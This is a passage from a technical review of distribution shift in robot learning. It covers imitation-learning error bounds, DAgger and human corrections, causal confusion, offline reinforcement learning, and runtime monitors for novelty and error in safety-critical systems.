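The varied recordings may not be the only reason for the policy's success, because it also receives a list of object positions from a separate network. When Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the listed positions but left the images unchanged, success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. The policy evidently relies more on the list than on remembered movements, but they didn't measure how much the list and the recordings each contribute. The list also covers only the kinds of object in LIBERO. When objects looked different, their policy succeeded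 72% of the time, compared with 96% for π0.5, because they never varied colours or textures.

### One demonstration followed by practice

A team may have only one demonstration of a new task. Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, tested how far π0.5 could get from there. They used ten long LIBERO tasks and four kitchen tasks from the simulator RoboCasa. Their method, MIDAS, has two stages:

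1. Fine-tune π0.5 on the demonstration by behaviour cloning, then freeze its weights.
2. Let the robot practise. The frozen policy proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small second network outputs a corrected version. Reinforcement learning trains this network with a reward that depends only on whether the task is complete.

Successes are rare at first, so Kowshik and colleagues draw a fifth of each training batch from successful attempts alone. The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

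| Training on the new task | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One demonstration | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| One demonstration, then imitation of the robot's own successes | 39.0% | 34.0% |
| One demonstration, then practice with MIDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

The RoboCasa averages exclude one task, loading a dishwasher, on which every method scored 0%. Practice without the demonstration failed completely on LIBERO because the robot never had a success to learn from. Cloning alone improved on LIBERO with more demonstrations, reaching 56.3% with three per task and 78.1% with five.

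Kowshik and colleagues used a real two-armed robot to collect about 350 practice attempts per task over five to six hours. The success rate rose from 40% to 67% on a task with blocks and from 27% to 80% on one with a knife and a donut. Each rate comes from 15 test runs, so the first gain could be due to chance.

Kowshik and colleagues then changed the LIBERO tasks after training. Each cell gives success before and after the change.

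| Change | Tasks | One demonstration | With practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instruction | 10 | 33.5% → 34.7% | 91.2% → 90.2% |
| Objects look different | 5 | 38.9% → 31.3% | 88.7% → 82.0% |
| Objects up to 5 cm away | 3 | 13.3% → 10.4% | 85.8% → 63.6% |
| Objects up to 10 cm away | 3 | 13.3% → 6.4% | 85.8% → 35.6% |
| Objects up to 20 cm away | 3 | 13.3% → 2.2% | 85.8% → 14.2% |
| Same kind of object, new shape | 4 | 25.8% → 6.3% | 92.5% → 29.0% |
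| Two objects swap positions | 5 | 38.9% → 0% | 88.7% → 0% |
| Different target object | 1 | 37.3% → 0% | 98.7% → 2.0% |

Replacing the target object cut both policies' success rates to nearly zero, but this result comes from a single task, in which another object replaced a book. Policies can sometimes handle new objects, as π0.5 did in 70% of attempts in Xu and colleagues' test. The results for new shapes suggest that success depends largely on whether the old grip still works. After practice, the policy succeeded in 90.7% of attempts with a differently shaped bowl that it could grasp as before, but in less than 3% in two tasks where the new shape required a different grip.

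The swapped positions are stronger evidence of a limit, because success fell to zero in all five tasks even though every object was familiar. Results stayed steady when the instructions were reworded, but this is little evidence of how well the policies understood language, since each policy learned only one task and could perform it without using the instructions.

Practice can extend what the robot learned from the demonstration, but only gradually. Kowshik and colleagues widened the area in which objects could appear from 5 to 10 to 20 cm, each time waiting until success passed 60%. In two tasks, this raised success at 10 cm from 18.3% to 52.0% without further demonstrations, compared with 72.3% from cloning 50 human demonstrations. The variety of those 50 demonstrations seems to matter more than their number. When they instead trained π0.5 on 50 successful runs by the practised policy,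 the resulting policy handled displaced objects even worse than the practised one.

### Whether large-scale pretraining removes the problem

Task shift can still cause failures in robot models that build on networks trained on much of the web, even though that training data already includes drums, crates and most ways of asking for them. π0.5 builds on a pretrained vision-language model, but it scored 0% on Kowshik and colleagues' tasks without a demonstration. Gao and colleagues also saw open VLAs perform poorly on new instructions in real-robot trials.

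*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the objection better support. The team used reinforcement learning in simulation, without demonstrations, to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that reasons in text before it answers. In each round, the model receives camera images, reasons about the task and outputs the gripper's next position and orientation.

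On the standard LIBERO tasks, the reasoning model succeeded in 74.4% of attempts and π0.5 in 96.9%. With a new task in a familiar scene, the reasoning model still succeeded in 57.4%, while Tang and colleagues give 0.75% for π0.5. That figure matches the LIBERO-PRO leaderboard, so it may reflect the old instruction, and 26% could be a fairer estimate, though still far below the reasoning model's result. On LIBERO-Plus, which mostly changes what the robot sees, the reasoning model lost 12.2 points and π0.5 lost 11.2, so reasoning seems to help with task shift in particular.

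Before the reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in only 1.6% of LIBERO attempts, so pretraining alone did not produce this result. Stronger general models succeed much more often without such training. Tang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without training it on these tasks, and it succeeded in 80.6% of attempts at its highest reasoning effort and 49.3% at medium effort.

Success rates are lower on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated table-top tasks that Tang and colleagues excluded from training. Their model succeeded in 37.3% of attempts. Among four generalist policies trained on DROID, a large dataset of real-robot recordings, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy reached 36.8%, π0.5 28.0%, DreamZero 25.7% and GR00T N1.6 7.2%. Tang and colleagues note that agents built on GPT-6 Astra have outperformed the best earlier policies on this benchmark. Pretraining has therefore made task shift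 less severe, especially for new instructions, but has not removed it.

The reasoning also takes time. Tang and colleagues' model needs about 4.3 seconds for each round, even on a fast data-centre chip, and its success on LIBERO falls from 74.4% to 21.9% at a low effort setting. A warehouse vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels more than eight metres in 4.3 seconds. Such a model could work out which bay a new instruction refers to, but a faster controller would have to decide when to brake.

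## Shift that comes from the robot's own policy

In a policy-induced shift, the robot's own actions lead it into states missing from its training data, as when a cloned policy takes a corner too wide. A very good demonstrator can make this worse. If the driver always keeps the vehicle within 10 cm of the middle of the aisle, the recordings never show how to return to the middle from 20 cm away.

### How the cost of errors grows with the length of a task

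Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let a task last T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for every step the vehicle spends off its route. Let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The argument has three steps:

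1. Until its first error, the policy has acted exactly like the expert, so it is still in states that the expert visits and ε applies.
2. The chances of a first error at each of the T steps therefore add up to at most Tε.
3. After that error, the policy may be in unfamiliar states and get everything wrong. This costs at most 1 per remaining step, so at most T.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, this bound is 10, out of a possible 100. The expected extra cost reaches 10 only if the policy gets the first step wrong in 10% of runs and makes no other errors on the expert's route. If errors are equally likely at every step, the same argument gives about 5.

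Such growth does occur in some problems. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a model that predicts a sequence one item at a time. The model makes one error per 1,000 predictions when its input is the correct previous item. When its input is its own previous prediction, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 errors in 100 steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

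The bound improves if ε is the error rate on the states that the policy itself visits. To prove this, Ross and colleagues compare policies that hand control to the expert after 0, 1, 2, … T steps. Consecutive policies differ in a single step. If the learned policy errs in that step and the expert then takes over, the total cost rises by at most some amount u. Adding up the T differences gives an extra cost of at most uTε. If the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the bound is 0.1.

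The number u depends on how easily the expert can recover from an error. A driver who takes control when the vehicle is 20 cm from the middle of the aisle needs only a few steps to return. If the vehicle has rolled off a loading dock, no driver can help, so u can be as large as T and the bound is 10 again. The two bounds also use different error rates, one on the driver's states and the other on the policy's own states. A low error on the driver's states is easy to check against the recording. It is harder to check on the policy's own states, which are more varied and change with every update.

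### Collecting data where the robot goes

Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains the policy on the states it visits:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits. In early rounds the expert can take some of the actions, so that the robot spends less time in states that only a bad policy would reach.
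3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to all earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on ε_N, the lowest average error that any single policy of the chosen kind could reach on the states from all N rounds. If N is roughly proportional to uT and each round supplies unlimited data, at least one of the learned policies falls short of the expert by at most uTε_N plus a constant that doesn't grow with T. The proof also assumes that the training error is strongly convex, which is generally false for neural networks. The guarantee is weak when ε_N is large, for instance because the camera doesn't capture what the expert reacted to.

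DAgger needs an expert who can give the correct action for any state the robot reaches. This is hard for people. In driving, for example, they would have to name the right steering angle without feeling how the vehicle responds. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes querying an expert this way as impractical in many settings. Many teams therefore use a "human-gated" version, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when they expect a failure. Both versions require running an imperfect policy on the robot to collect data.

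### When the expert has to be available

Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes by whether the policy class (all the policies the network can represent) includes the expert's policy, and by how well the demonstrations cover the states the robot will reach. Let C be the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learned policy visits a state to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the network represent the expert's policy? | Do the demonstrations cover the robot's states? | What is enough |
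|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Many demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, C is finite | Demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Repeated access to the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, the extra cost of plain behaviour cloning is at most CuTε or εT², whichever is smaller. In the running example with u = 1, the bound is 0.5 when C is 5. When C is 1,000, CuTε is 100, so the older bound of 10 applies. Spencer and colleagues' method, ALICE, uses a simulator to find which states the policy visits, then corrects the training for the difference between these and the demonstrated states, for example by giving more weight to demonstrations from the states the policy visits. This brings the bound back to the order of Tε without new answers from the expert. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems belong to this regime.

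They also found that plain behaviour cloning did very well on the simulated benchmarks common in this field. Those benchmarks are in the easy regime, so a good score on them is poor evidence that a method prevents compounding errors.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, strengthened the case for plain cloning in the easy regime. They assume that the network can represent the expert, that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and that the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, if training minimises −log π(a | o), the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to T, and an interactive expert can't improve on this without further assumptions. The result is compatible with the εT² bound because that bound takes ε as given, whereas Foster and colleagues work out how much a policy can learn from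 a given number of complete demonstrations. They still expect interactive experts to help in practice, for reasons that the theory doesn't cover. For example, a driver who remembers that a worker just walked behind a rack is following a rule that a policy with only the current image can't represent.

### Misleading cues in the demonstrations

Cloned policies can also fail through causal confusion, which means relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, for example for a pedestrian. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recorded braking well but fails on the road, because the light doesn't come on until the car brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to respond to the pedestrian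 instead, so it drives better despite having less information.

A robot's previous action can mislead it in the same way. Suppose the driver brakes for 50 consecutive frames in a recording of 1,000. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong in only two frames, when braking begins and when it ends. It is 99.8% accurate on the recording, but when it drives, it never starts to brake. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats this "copycat problem" as a widespread form of causal confusion and proposes a remedy that needs only recordings.

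De Haan and colleagues reproduce driving results from earlier research that show the same pattern. In a near-photorealistic video game, a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. But when the networks drove, the one with past positions covered only about half the distance (145 versus 269) and needed about twice as many interventions.

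More recordings of ordinary driving don't solve this, because the brake light and the braking coincide in all of them and the extra data fits both explanations equally well. In de Haan and colleagues' simulated tests, policies that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match policies that couldn't, or never matched them.

Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal explanation. They argue that enough data would single out the right rule if the recordings included every relevant variable and covered every combination of values. They attribute the failure to limited data or a limited network, made worse by feedback from the robot's actions to its inputs. Under either explanation, the policy needs examples in which the misleading cue does not match the right action. DAgger can supply them because when the vehicle brakes by mistake, the light comes on and the expert's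 answer is to keep driving.

De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, then search for the subset that works. They either run the resulting policies and compare their rewards, or query the expert only where the policies disagree. This took orders of magnitude fewer queries than DAgger. However, the number of subsets doubles with each added input, and the method must first separate a camera image into meaningful factors.

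### Continuous actions and action chunks

The εT² bound treats every action as either right or wrong, but a steering angle almost never matches the driver's exactly. A policy that is always within a hundredth of a degree still counts as wrong at every step, which makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the errors instead and found that compounding can be much worse than quadratic. They constructed problems in which the ratio of the error in use to the error on the demonstrations grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. At 5% growth per step, a 1 mm deviation reaches 13 cm after 100 steps and about 17 m after 200. Errors can compound this way even in a stable system, where the effect of any single disturbance fades by itself.

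The difficulty comes from not knowing the exact dynamics. For example, two vehicles might respond slightly differently to steering, and each driver's habits might keep their own vehicle steady but make the other swing more and more widely. If the demonstrations could have come from either vehicle, a policy that imitates them closely will destabilise one of the two.

This worst-case result applies to smooth policies that choose each action from the current state alone, with at most a fixed amount of random noise. It also covers offline reinforcement learning from expert demonstrations. It doesn't apply if the demonstrations are spread out enough, or if the policy commits to several actions at a time. If the system is unstable by itself, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

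Many current robot policies use action chunking, which means they predict a sequence of actions and execute all of them before using a new observation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a stable system, long enough chunks keep the policy's error during execution within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. During a chunk, the policy's errors can't affect its next decision, and the system's stability has time to reduce the deviation. A policy that predicts eight actions but executes only one before its next observation doesn't get this benefit. Robot arms often meet the stability condition, because a separate fast controller pulls the hand towards each commanded position.

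For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's commands in some of the demonstrations, but record the commands the expert intended. The demonstrations then include recoveries without anyone having to run the learned policy. On a simulated running robot, this worked about as well as methods that collect data over several rounds.

Chunking makes a robot slower to react. A vehicle that moves at 2 m/s and executes half a second of commands at a time can travel a metre before it responds to a worker who steps into the aisle.

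### Human corrections on current robots

Corrections add data as well as new kinds of states, so a fair test has to keep the amount of data the same. *DreamVLA* (2026) includes such a test, with four simulated humanoid tasks and 100 attempts for each figure:

| Training data | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert runs | 0% | 51% | 59% | 0% |
| 800 expert runs | 0% | 54% | 57% | 0% |
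| 800 runs, including three rounds of DAgger | 54% | 60% | 69% | 18% |

Quadrupling the number of ordinary demonstrations made almost no difference. DAgger turned complete failure into partial success on two tasks. Its gains on the other two were smaller and could be due to chance.

Corrections often produce large gains on real robots. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), average progress through two tasks, folding a box and hanging up a jacket, rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of DAgger and to 79.8% after two. Each round let the robot reach later stages of the task, where people could then correct new errors. Training on only the segments in which a person had control gave 69.8% after two rounds, so the rest of each corrected run was also useful. The clothes-folding system in *DeMaVLA* (2026) records only the human-controlled segments. Its developers use how often people intervene to judge whether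 the robot still needs more corrections.

*Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (Zhu, Yao et al., 2026) used DAgger on a robot with two 20-joint hands. When the operator expects a failure, the robot returns to a position from the last five seconds, so the correction starts before the error has grown. The operator then matches the pose of the robot's hand before taking over. Otherwise the recording would begin with the operator's hand moving into place, and the policy would learn that movement as part of the recovery.

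After training with DAgger, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials on three of five tasks with a marker pen, including removing its cap and writing a word. A policy with a true success rate of 86% would pass 20 trials in a row about one time in 20. The tests also used only starting positions within the range covered by the training data. Zhu and colleagues could not use DAgger to teach the robot to rotate the pen in its hand, because moving the hand back doesn't return the pen to where it was.

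Retraining a large model after every round is slow. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the VLA π0.5 unchanged and trains a small network to add a correction to its actions. The network learns during operation, whenever a person takes over. With two hours of human data, success at inserting a plug into a socket rose from 10.0% to 53.3%, which was higher than the rate for a human-gated version of DAgger on the same task.

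Their method depends on not giving the small network π0.5's action, a_base, as an input. The network is trained to predict the correction, a_human − a_base. If a_base is also an input, the network can cancel it and then has to learn the entire human action from a few corrections. Guo and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes equivalent to behaviour cloning, regardless of the amount of data.

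Imitating the corrections also limits the robot to what the person can do. In *BEE* (2026), a model predicts how a person would correct each action and how consistent those corrections are in each direction. Reinforcement learning can then explore more freely in directions where the corrections are less consistent. *BEE* averaged 91.2% success on three real tasks, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other reinforcement-learning methods. *Learning from Failure* (2026) uses no human corrections and instead works out better actions for failed runs with learned models of dynamics and value. This raised average success on seven real tasks from 40.0% to 81.0%, but the result depends on how accurate those models are in the states where the robot failed.

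### Learning from recordings without copying them

Like behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recordings, but it looks for actions that earn more reward than the recorded ones. The robot therefore has to estimate the value of actions that are not in the recordings, and it tends to choose the ones whose value it has overestimated.

Suppose one action in the recordings is worth 50 points, and its estimate is accurate. Ten untried actions are each worth 40, but their estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of these ten estimates averages about 55 and exceeds 50 in 82% of cases, so the robot usually picks a worse action. Training also uses the highest estimate in each state to update the values of earlier states, which spreads the error backwards through the task. An offline learner can't discover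 the mistake by trying the action, as a robot learning by trial and error would.

The conservative remedy is to lower the estimates for actions that the data don't support. Conservative Q-learning, a widely used version from 2020, adds a term to the training error:

α × [ average estimate for the actions the policy prefers − average estimate for the recorded actions ].

Minimising this term lowers the value of attractive but untested actions and raises the value of recorded ones. The weight α sets how cautious the result is. In the example, subtracting 20 points from every untried action reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 82% to about 1%. But if one of those actions were really worth 60, the robot would now usually fail to choose it. The method therefore works better for a vehicle whose recordings already contain good driving than for one that needs to discover a new manoeuvre.

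### Whether this is distribution shift at all

Wibowo and colleagues use "distribution shift" only for changes in mechanisms, so they describe the offline case as a problem of data coverage. Sinha and colleagues also include policy-induced shift, as do Spencer and colleagues, who call it covariate shift. That term fits closely because the frequency of the states changes while the right action in each state stays the same.

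The source of the shift affects what engineers should do with their old data, and Wibowo and colleagues' distinction helps them decide. If the brakes have worn, the old recordings of stopping distances are wrong, and engineers should replace them. If an updated policy only drives faster, the old recordings are still correct but don't include stops from high speed, so engineers should add some.

Whether policy-induced shift counts as distribution shift also affects what developers test. Suppose a company has checked its vehicle under new lamps, new racks and worn brakes, and then installs the faster policy. A checklist based only on changed mechanisms would not require a new test. Yet the vehicle, like Sinha and colleagues' aggressively flown drone, may now make wrong predictions, in this case about how workers react to it. Counting policy-induced shift is therefore safer when deciding when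 to test again.

Sinha and colleagues also point out that a robot can limit this kind of shift through its own decisions. For example, a drone can avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. It then needs its fallback less often and is easier to monitor. Similarly, the vehicle can return to the speed at which its recordings were made, even though it can't change the wet floor. As with conservative reinforcement learning, the drawback is that a robot that stays within its data learns little about anything else.

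### The same policy, executed differently

A policy-implementation shift can come from quantization, from pruning, or from a slower computer that adds delay.

Quantization errors can compound in the same way as imitation errors. Suppose a quantized version of the vehicle's policy picks a different action in 0.1% of the states that the original visits. If we treat the original policy as the expert, the εT² bound allows an extra cost of up to 10 over 100 steps. Engineers therefore have to test the quantized policy by letting it drive, not only by comparing the two versions on stored images.

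Delay can be harmful even if every action is the one the original would have chosen. On the dry floor, the vehicle needs 34 cm to stop from 2 m/s, and it starts braking 50 cm before a rack. An extra delay of 80 milliseconds uses up the remaining 16 cm.

Experiments on related changes suggest that how a policy is run matters a great deal. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing policy did much worse on the real arm when its training had not varied the time between actions. Zhang and colleagues took networks already trained for a simulated tool-hanging task and changed only how many predicted actions the robot executed before looking again. Executing slightly more actions improved success considerably. Tang and colleagues' reasoning model lost most of its success on the LIBERO benchmark when it ran at a low effort setting with the same parameters.

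None of these experiments measured quantization or pruning, so they don't show how much precision a given policy can lose. But a team compressing its own policy has an advantage over one imitating a person, because the original network can act as the expert at any time. Engineers could apply DAgger without a human expert by running the quantized policy in a simulator, querying the original network for the right action in every state the quantized policy reaches, and retraining the quantized policy on those actions.

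## Which shifts matter most for safe decisions

How unfamiliar a change looks doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. If someone paints the racks in a warehouse orange, every camera image may differ from the training data while a warehouse vehicle keeps driving safely. A film of oil on the floor may not change the images but still cause a collision. A company with limited time for testing therefore needs to know which changes are likely to cause harm.

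### Definitions of an unknown situation

In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) looked for a definition of "unknown" that would help engineers judge the safety of a robot trained by reinforcement learning. A situation can be unknown because the environment changed after training, because the robot never explored that part of the environment, or because the network learned too little from what the robot did encounter. Engineers can find gaps in exploration or learning by testing in the training environment, but not later changes to the environment.

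Under the strictest definition, a situation is unknown unless the robot met exactly that situation in training. This is attractive for safety because engineers have already seen how the robot behaves in every known situation. But a vehicle that had braked at 4.00 and 4.02 metres from a rack in training would have to treat 4.01 metres as unknown.

More practical definitions count a situation as known if it is similar enough to the training data. Haider and colleagues list several ways to measure similarity, including:

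- the distance ‖s − s′‖ between the current state and a state from training
- the sum of such distances over a whole trajectory
- the error ‖f(s, a) − s′‖ of a model *f* that learned in training to predict the next state
- the difference in expected future reward.

These measures can disagree. When the vehicle starts to brake on oil, its position and speed are familiar, so the distance between states is small. A moment later, the prediction error is large because the vehicle has hardly slowed down. Future reward is probably closest to what matters for safety, but a deployed robot usually doesn't receive a reward.

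### Harmless and harmful changes to one task

Haider and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and moves it to a goal. The arm receives the positions and movements of its gripper and the box, but no images. They trained a policy, froze it, and ran it for 100 episodes in the original environment and in each of five altered ones. They counted an episode as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor or dropped onto the table from more than 10 cm.

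| Environment | Episodes completed | Episodes with a drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 0 |
| Box starts near the edge of the table | 89 | 12 |
| Box is 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 |
| Sphere replaces the box | 56 | 36 |
| Box is twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 |
| Box moves by itself at 0.25 m/s | 44 | 68 |

The success rate is a poor measure of safety here. With the heavy box, only 18 episodes failed but 30 included a drop, so the arm dropped the box in at least 12 successful episodes. With the large box, 86 episodes failed but only 52 included a drop, so at least 34 failures were harmless as measured by drops.

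The type of shift is also a poor guide to the number of drops. The changes in size, shape and position, which are task shifts, led to between 12 and 52 drops. The changes in weight and motion, which are dynamics shifts, led to 30 and 68. The ranges overlap, and the differences within each type are large.

Haider and colleagues then tested three detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest training state, one predicts several future states, and one predicts the next state from the current state and action. All three detected changes in the environment well. On average, a detector gave a random step from an altered environment a higher score than a random step from the original about 90% of the time.

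The detectors did much worse at recognising danger. Averaged over the five changes, in episodes that had a drop, they raised the alarm early enough to prevent it 52%, 55% and 65% of the time. They also raised an alarm in 85%, 84% and 81% of the episodes without a drop. These alarms correctly signalled that the environment had changed, but a robot that stopped for all of them would get little work done.

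### Monitoring for errors and monitoring for novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should look for the model's errors and not for unfamiliar inputs. For a model *f* and the correct answer Ω(x), they define the model's scope as

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) },

the set of inputs that the model gets right. An ideal monitor accepts everything inside this set and rejects everything outside it. The set differs from the training distribution in two ways, because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones.

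One example uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. A network classified 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% with a brightness setting doubled. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect novelty detector, using labels that showed which images came from outside the training distribution. They tested it in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of altered or unfamiliar images with two networks. In some scenarios, the unfamiliar images showed only kinds of object the network had never learned, so all its answers to them were wrong. Even there, the detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because these occurred on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the new images were blurred, brightened or manipulated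 to fool the network.

This approach is harder to apply to a robot's actions. A vehicle can usually steer round a rack in many acceptable ways, whereas an image of a cat has a correct label. Haider and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have a correct action to compare with. An error can also be harmless, such as misjudging a distance across an empty hall. Ideally, the monitor's target would be harm rather than error, but harm is even harder to label.

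Novelty detection also remains useful when a shift is severe. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The table gives percentages of all test images.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected |
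|---|---|---|
| Aircraft outside its planned approach | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar image | 4.1% | 15.0% |
| Signs of error inside the network | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 31.1% |

On these images, the error monitor, which looks for signs of error, caught about as many errors as the novelty monitor, which looks for unfamiliar images, and rejected fewer than half as many correct results. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument. But when Dario and colleagues added strong noise, the network failed on 81.6% of the images, and the error monitor caught only about 6% of those failures. It relies on the network's internal signals, which the noise also disturbs. The novelty monitor rejected every image.

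### Unknown hazards in the road-vehicle standard

ISO 21448, a car standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise without any malfunction because a system's specification or performance is inadequate, for instance when a camera system can't perceive its surroundings correctly (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022). ISO notes that such inadequacies are particularly relevant to machine learning. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as hardware failures.

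The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Orange racks that nobody had thought of would be unknown but harmless. Haider and colleagues describe "unknown unknowns" as conditions that nobody considered during design and that can lead to harmful behaviour. An oil spill would be one if the developers had only thought about dry and wet floors.

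*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards body ASAM, summarises the standard's goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low likelihood of meeting further unsafe ones. The second part is needed because nobody can test a scenario that nobody has thought of.

It takes a lot of driving to show that this likelihood is low. Suppose unknown hazards appear independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance of meeting none in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. If the warehouse vehicle runs for 10,000 hours without meeting one, the company can rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly one in 3,300 hours. This assumes that future hours will resemble past ones, so if the company adds a night shift, the 10,000 daytime hours provide little evidence about the new risk.

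### Three comparisons across types of shift

Few experiments apply several types of shift to the same policy. Gao and colleagues did so with physical robot arms in 885 of their ★-Gen trials. They tested three VLAs on four base tasks based on Bridge V2, a public dataset of robot demonstrations, and on 55 altered versions of those tasks. Each model had five trials per condition.

The models generally performed better under visual changes than under behavioural changes, which require different movements. Moving the camera was an exception and lowered performance more than other visual changes did. Gao and colleagues therefore advise researchers to prioritise behavioural changes and camera position over other visual changes. They say the priority of language depends on the application, since a robot that receives only a few fixed instructions doesn't need to understand unusual ones.

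None of these trials changed an object's weight or a surface's friction. The behavioural changes included new positions, shapes and table heights, so in this report's terms, the trials compare visual shift with task shift and provide no evidence about dynamics shift.

Gao and colleagues also calculated whether models that did well under one kind of change did well under another. The average correlation was 0.84 between different visual changes, but only 0.02 between changes from different categories. A good result with a new table colour therefore suggests a good result with a new plate colour, but is almost no help in predicting the result with a new table height. Within the semantic category the correlation was −0.07, so performance under one change doesn't always predict performance under another of the same kind. These correlations are weak evidence, because a comparison of three models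 presumably gives only three points for each.

The second comparison uses HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Wibowo and colleagues took the results from an existing benchmark, Robust Gymnasium. The policy trained without noise and achieved a return of 5,751. Random noise was then present either in what the runner observed or in the actions it carried out:

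| Standard deviation of the noise | Loss with noisy observations | Loss with noisy actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 84% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 89% | 47% |

By contrast, policies trained with noise in the reward did 10% to 18% better than the original when tested without noise. This result isn't comparable with the others, which came from disturbing a policy that had already been trained.

For the third comparison, Wibowo and colleagues built Gridworld, a 30-by-30 grid in which an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. They trained agents with PPO, DQN and A2C. After 250 episodes they changed one component and let the agents continue learning for another 150. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

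| Condition | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| 150 episodes after: obstacles start to move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| 150 episodes after: observed view shifts by one cell | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| 150 episodes after: agent starts from another side | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| 150 episodes after: new reward values | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| 150 episodes after: quantized outputs | 77% | 78% | 83% |

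The moving obstacles are a dynamics shift. DQN recovered from this change better than from any other, but for PPO it was the worst of the five. PPO was still improving when its view was shifted, so its 90% after that change doesn't mean that the shift helped, and it would have done slightly better without it. Results also varied widely between runs, so many of the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

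These success rates don't show performance immediately after a change. Each is an average over the preceding 50 episodes, so a single episode can move it by at most two percentage points. A vehicle may collide on its first trip across a newly wet floor, and good performance 150 trips later won't undo the collision.

### Whether some types deserve priority

Haider and colleagues describe risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. An argument that developers should deal with certain types of shift first could then run as follows:

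1. Some types cause more severe harm than others when they occur.
2. Those types are common enough for the harm to add up.
3. They are also hard to detect, or leave the robot little time to react.
4. These differences are similar across robots and learning methods.
5. Developers should therefore test for those types first, whatever robot they are building.

Most of the evidence for the first premise measures lost reward or lost success, not harm. Gao and colleagues ended a trial when the arm reached a dangerous or irrecoverable state, but they counted this the same as running out of time when calculating success rates. Reward is just as misleading in the first warehouse example, where a vehicle loses 1,100 points for a collision and one point for each second of delay, so waiting safely for 18 minutes scores about as badly as hitting somebody. The box drops are better evidence because each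 drop is itself a harmful event. They show large differences in harm, but more between individual changes than between types of shift.

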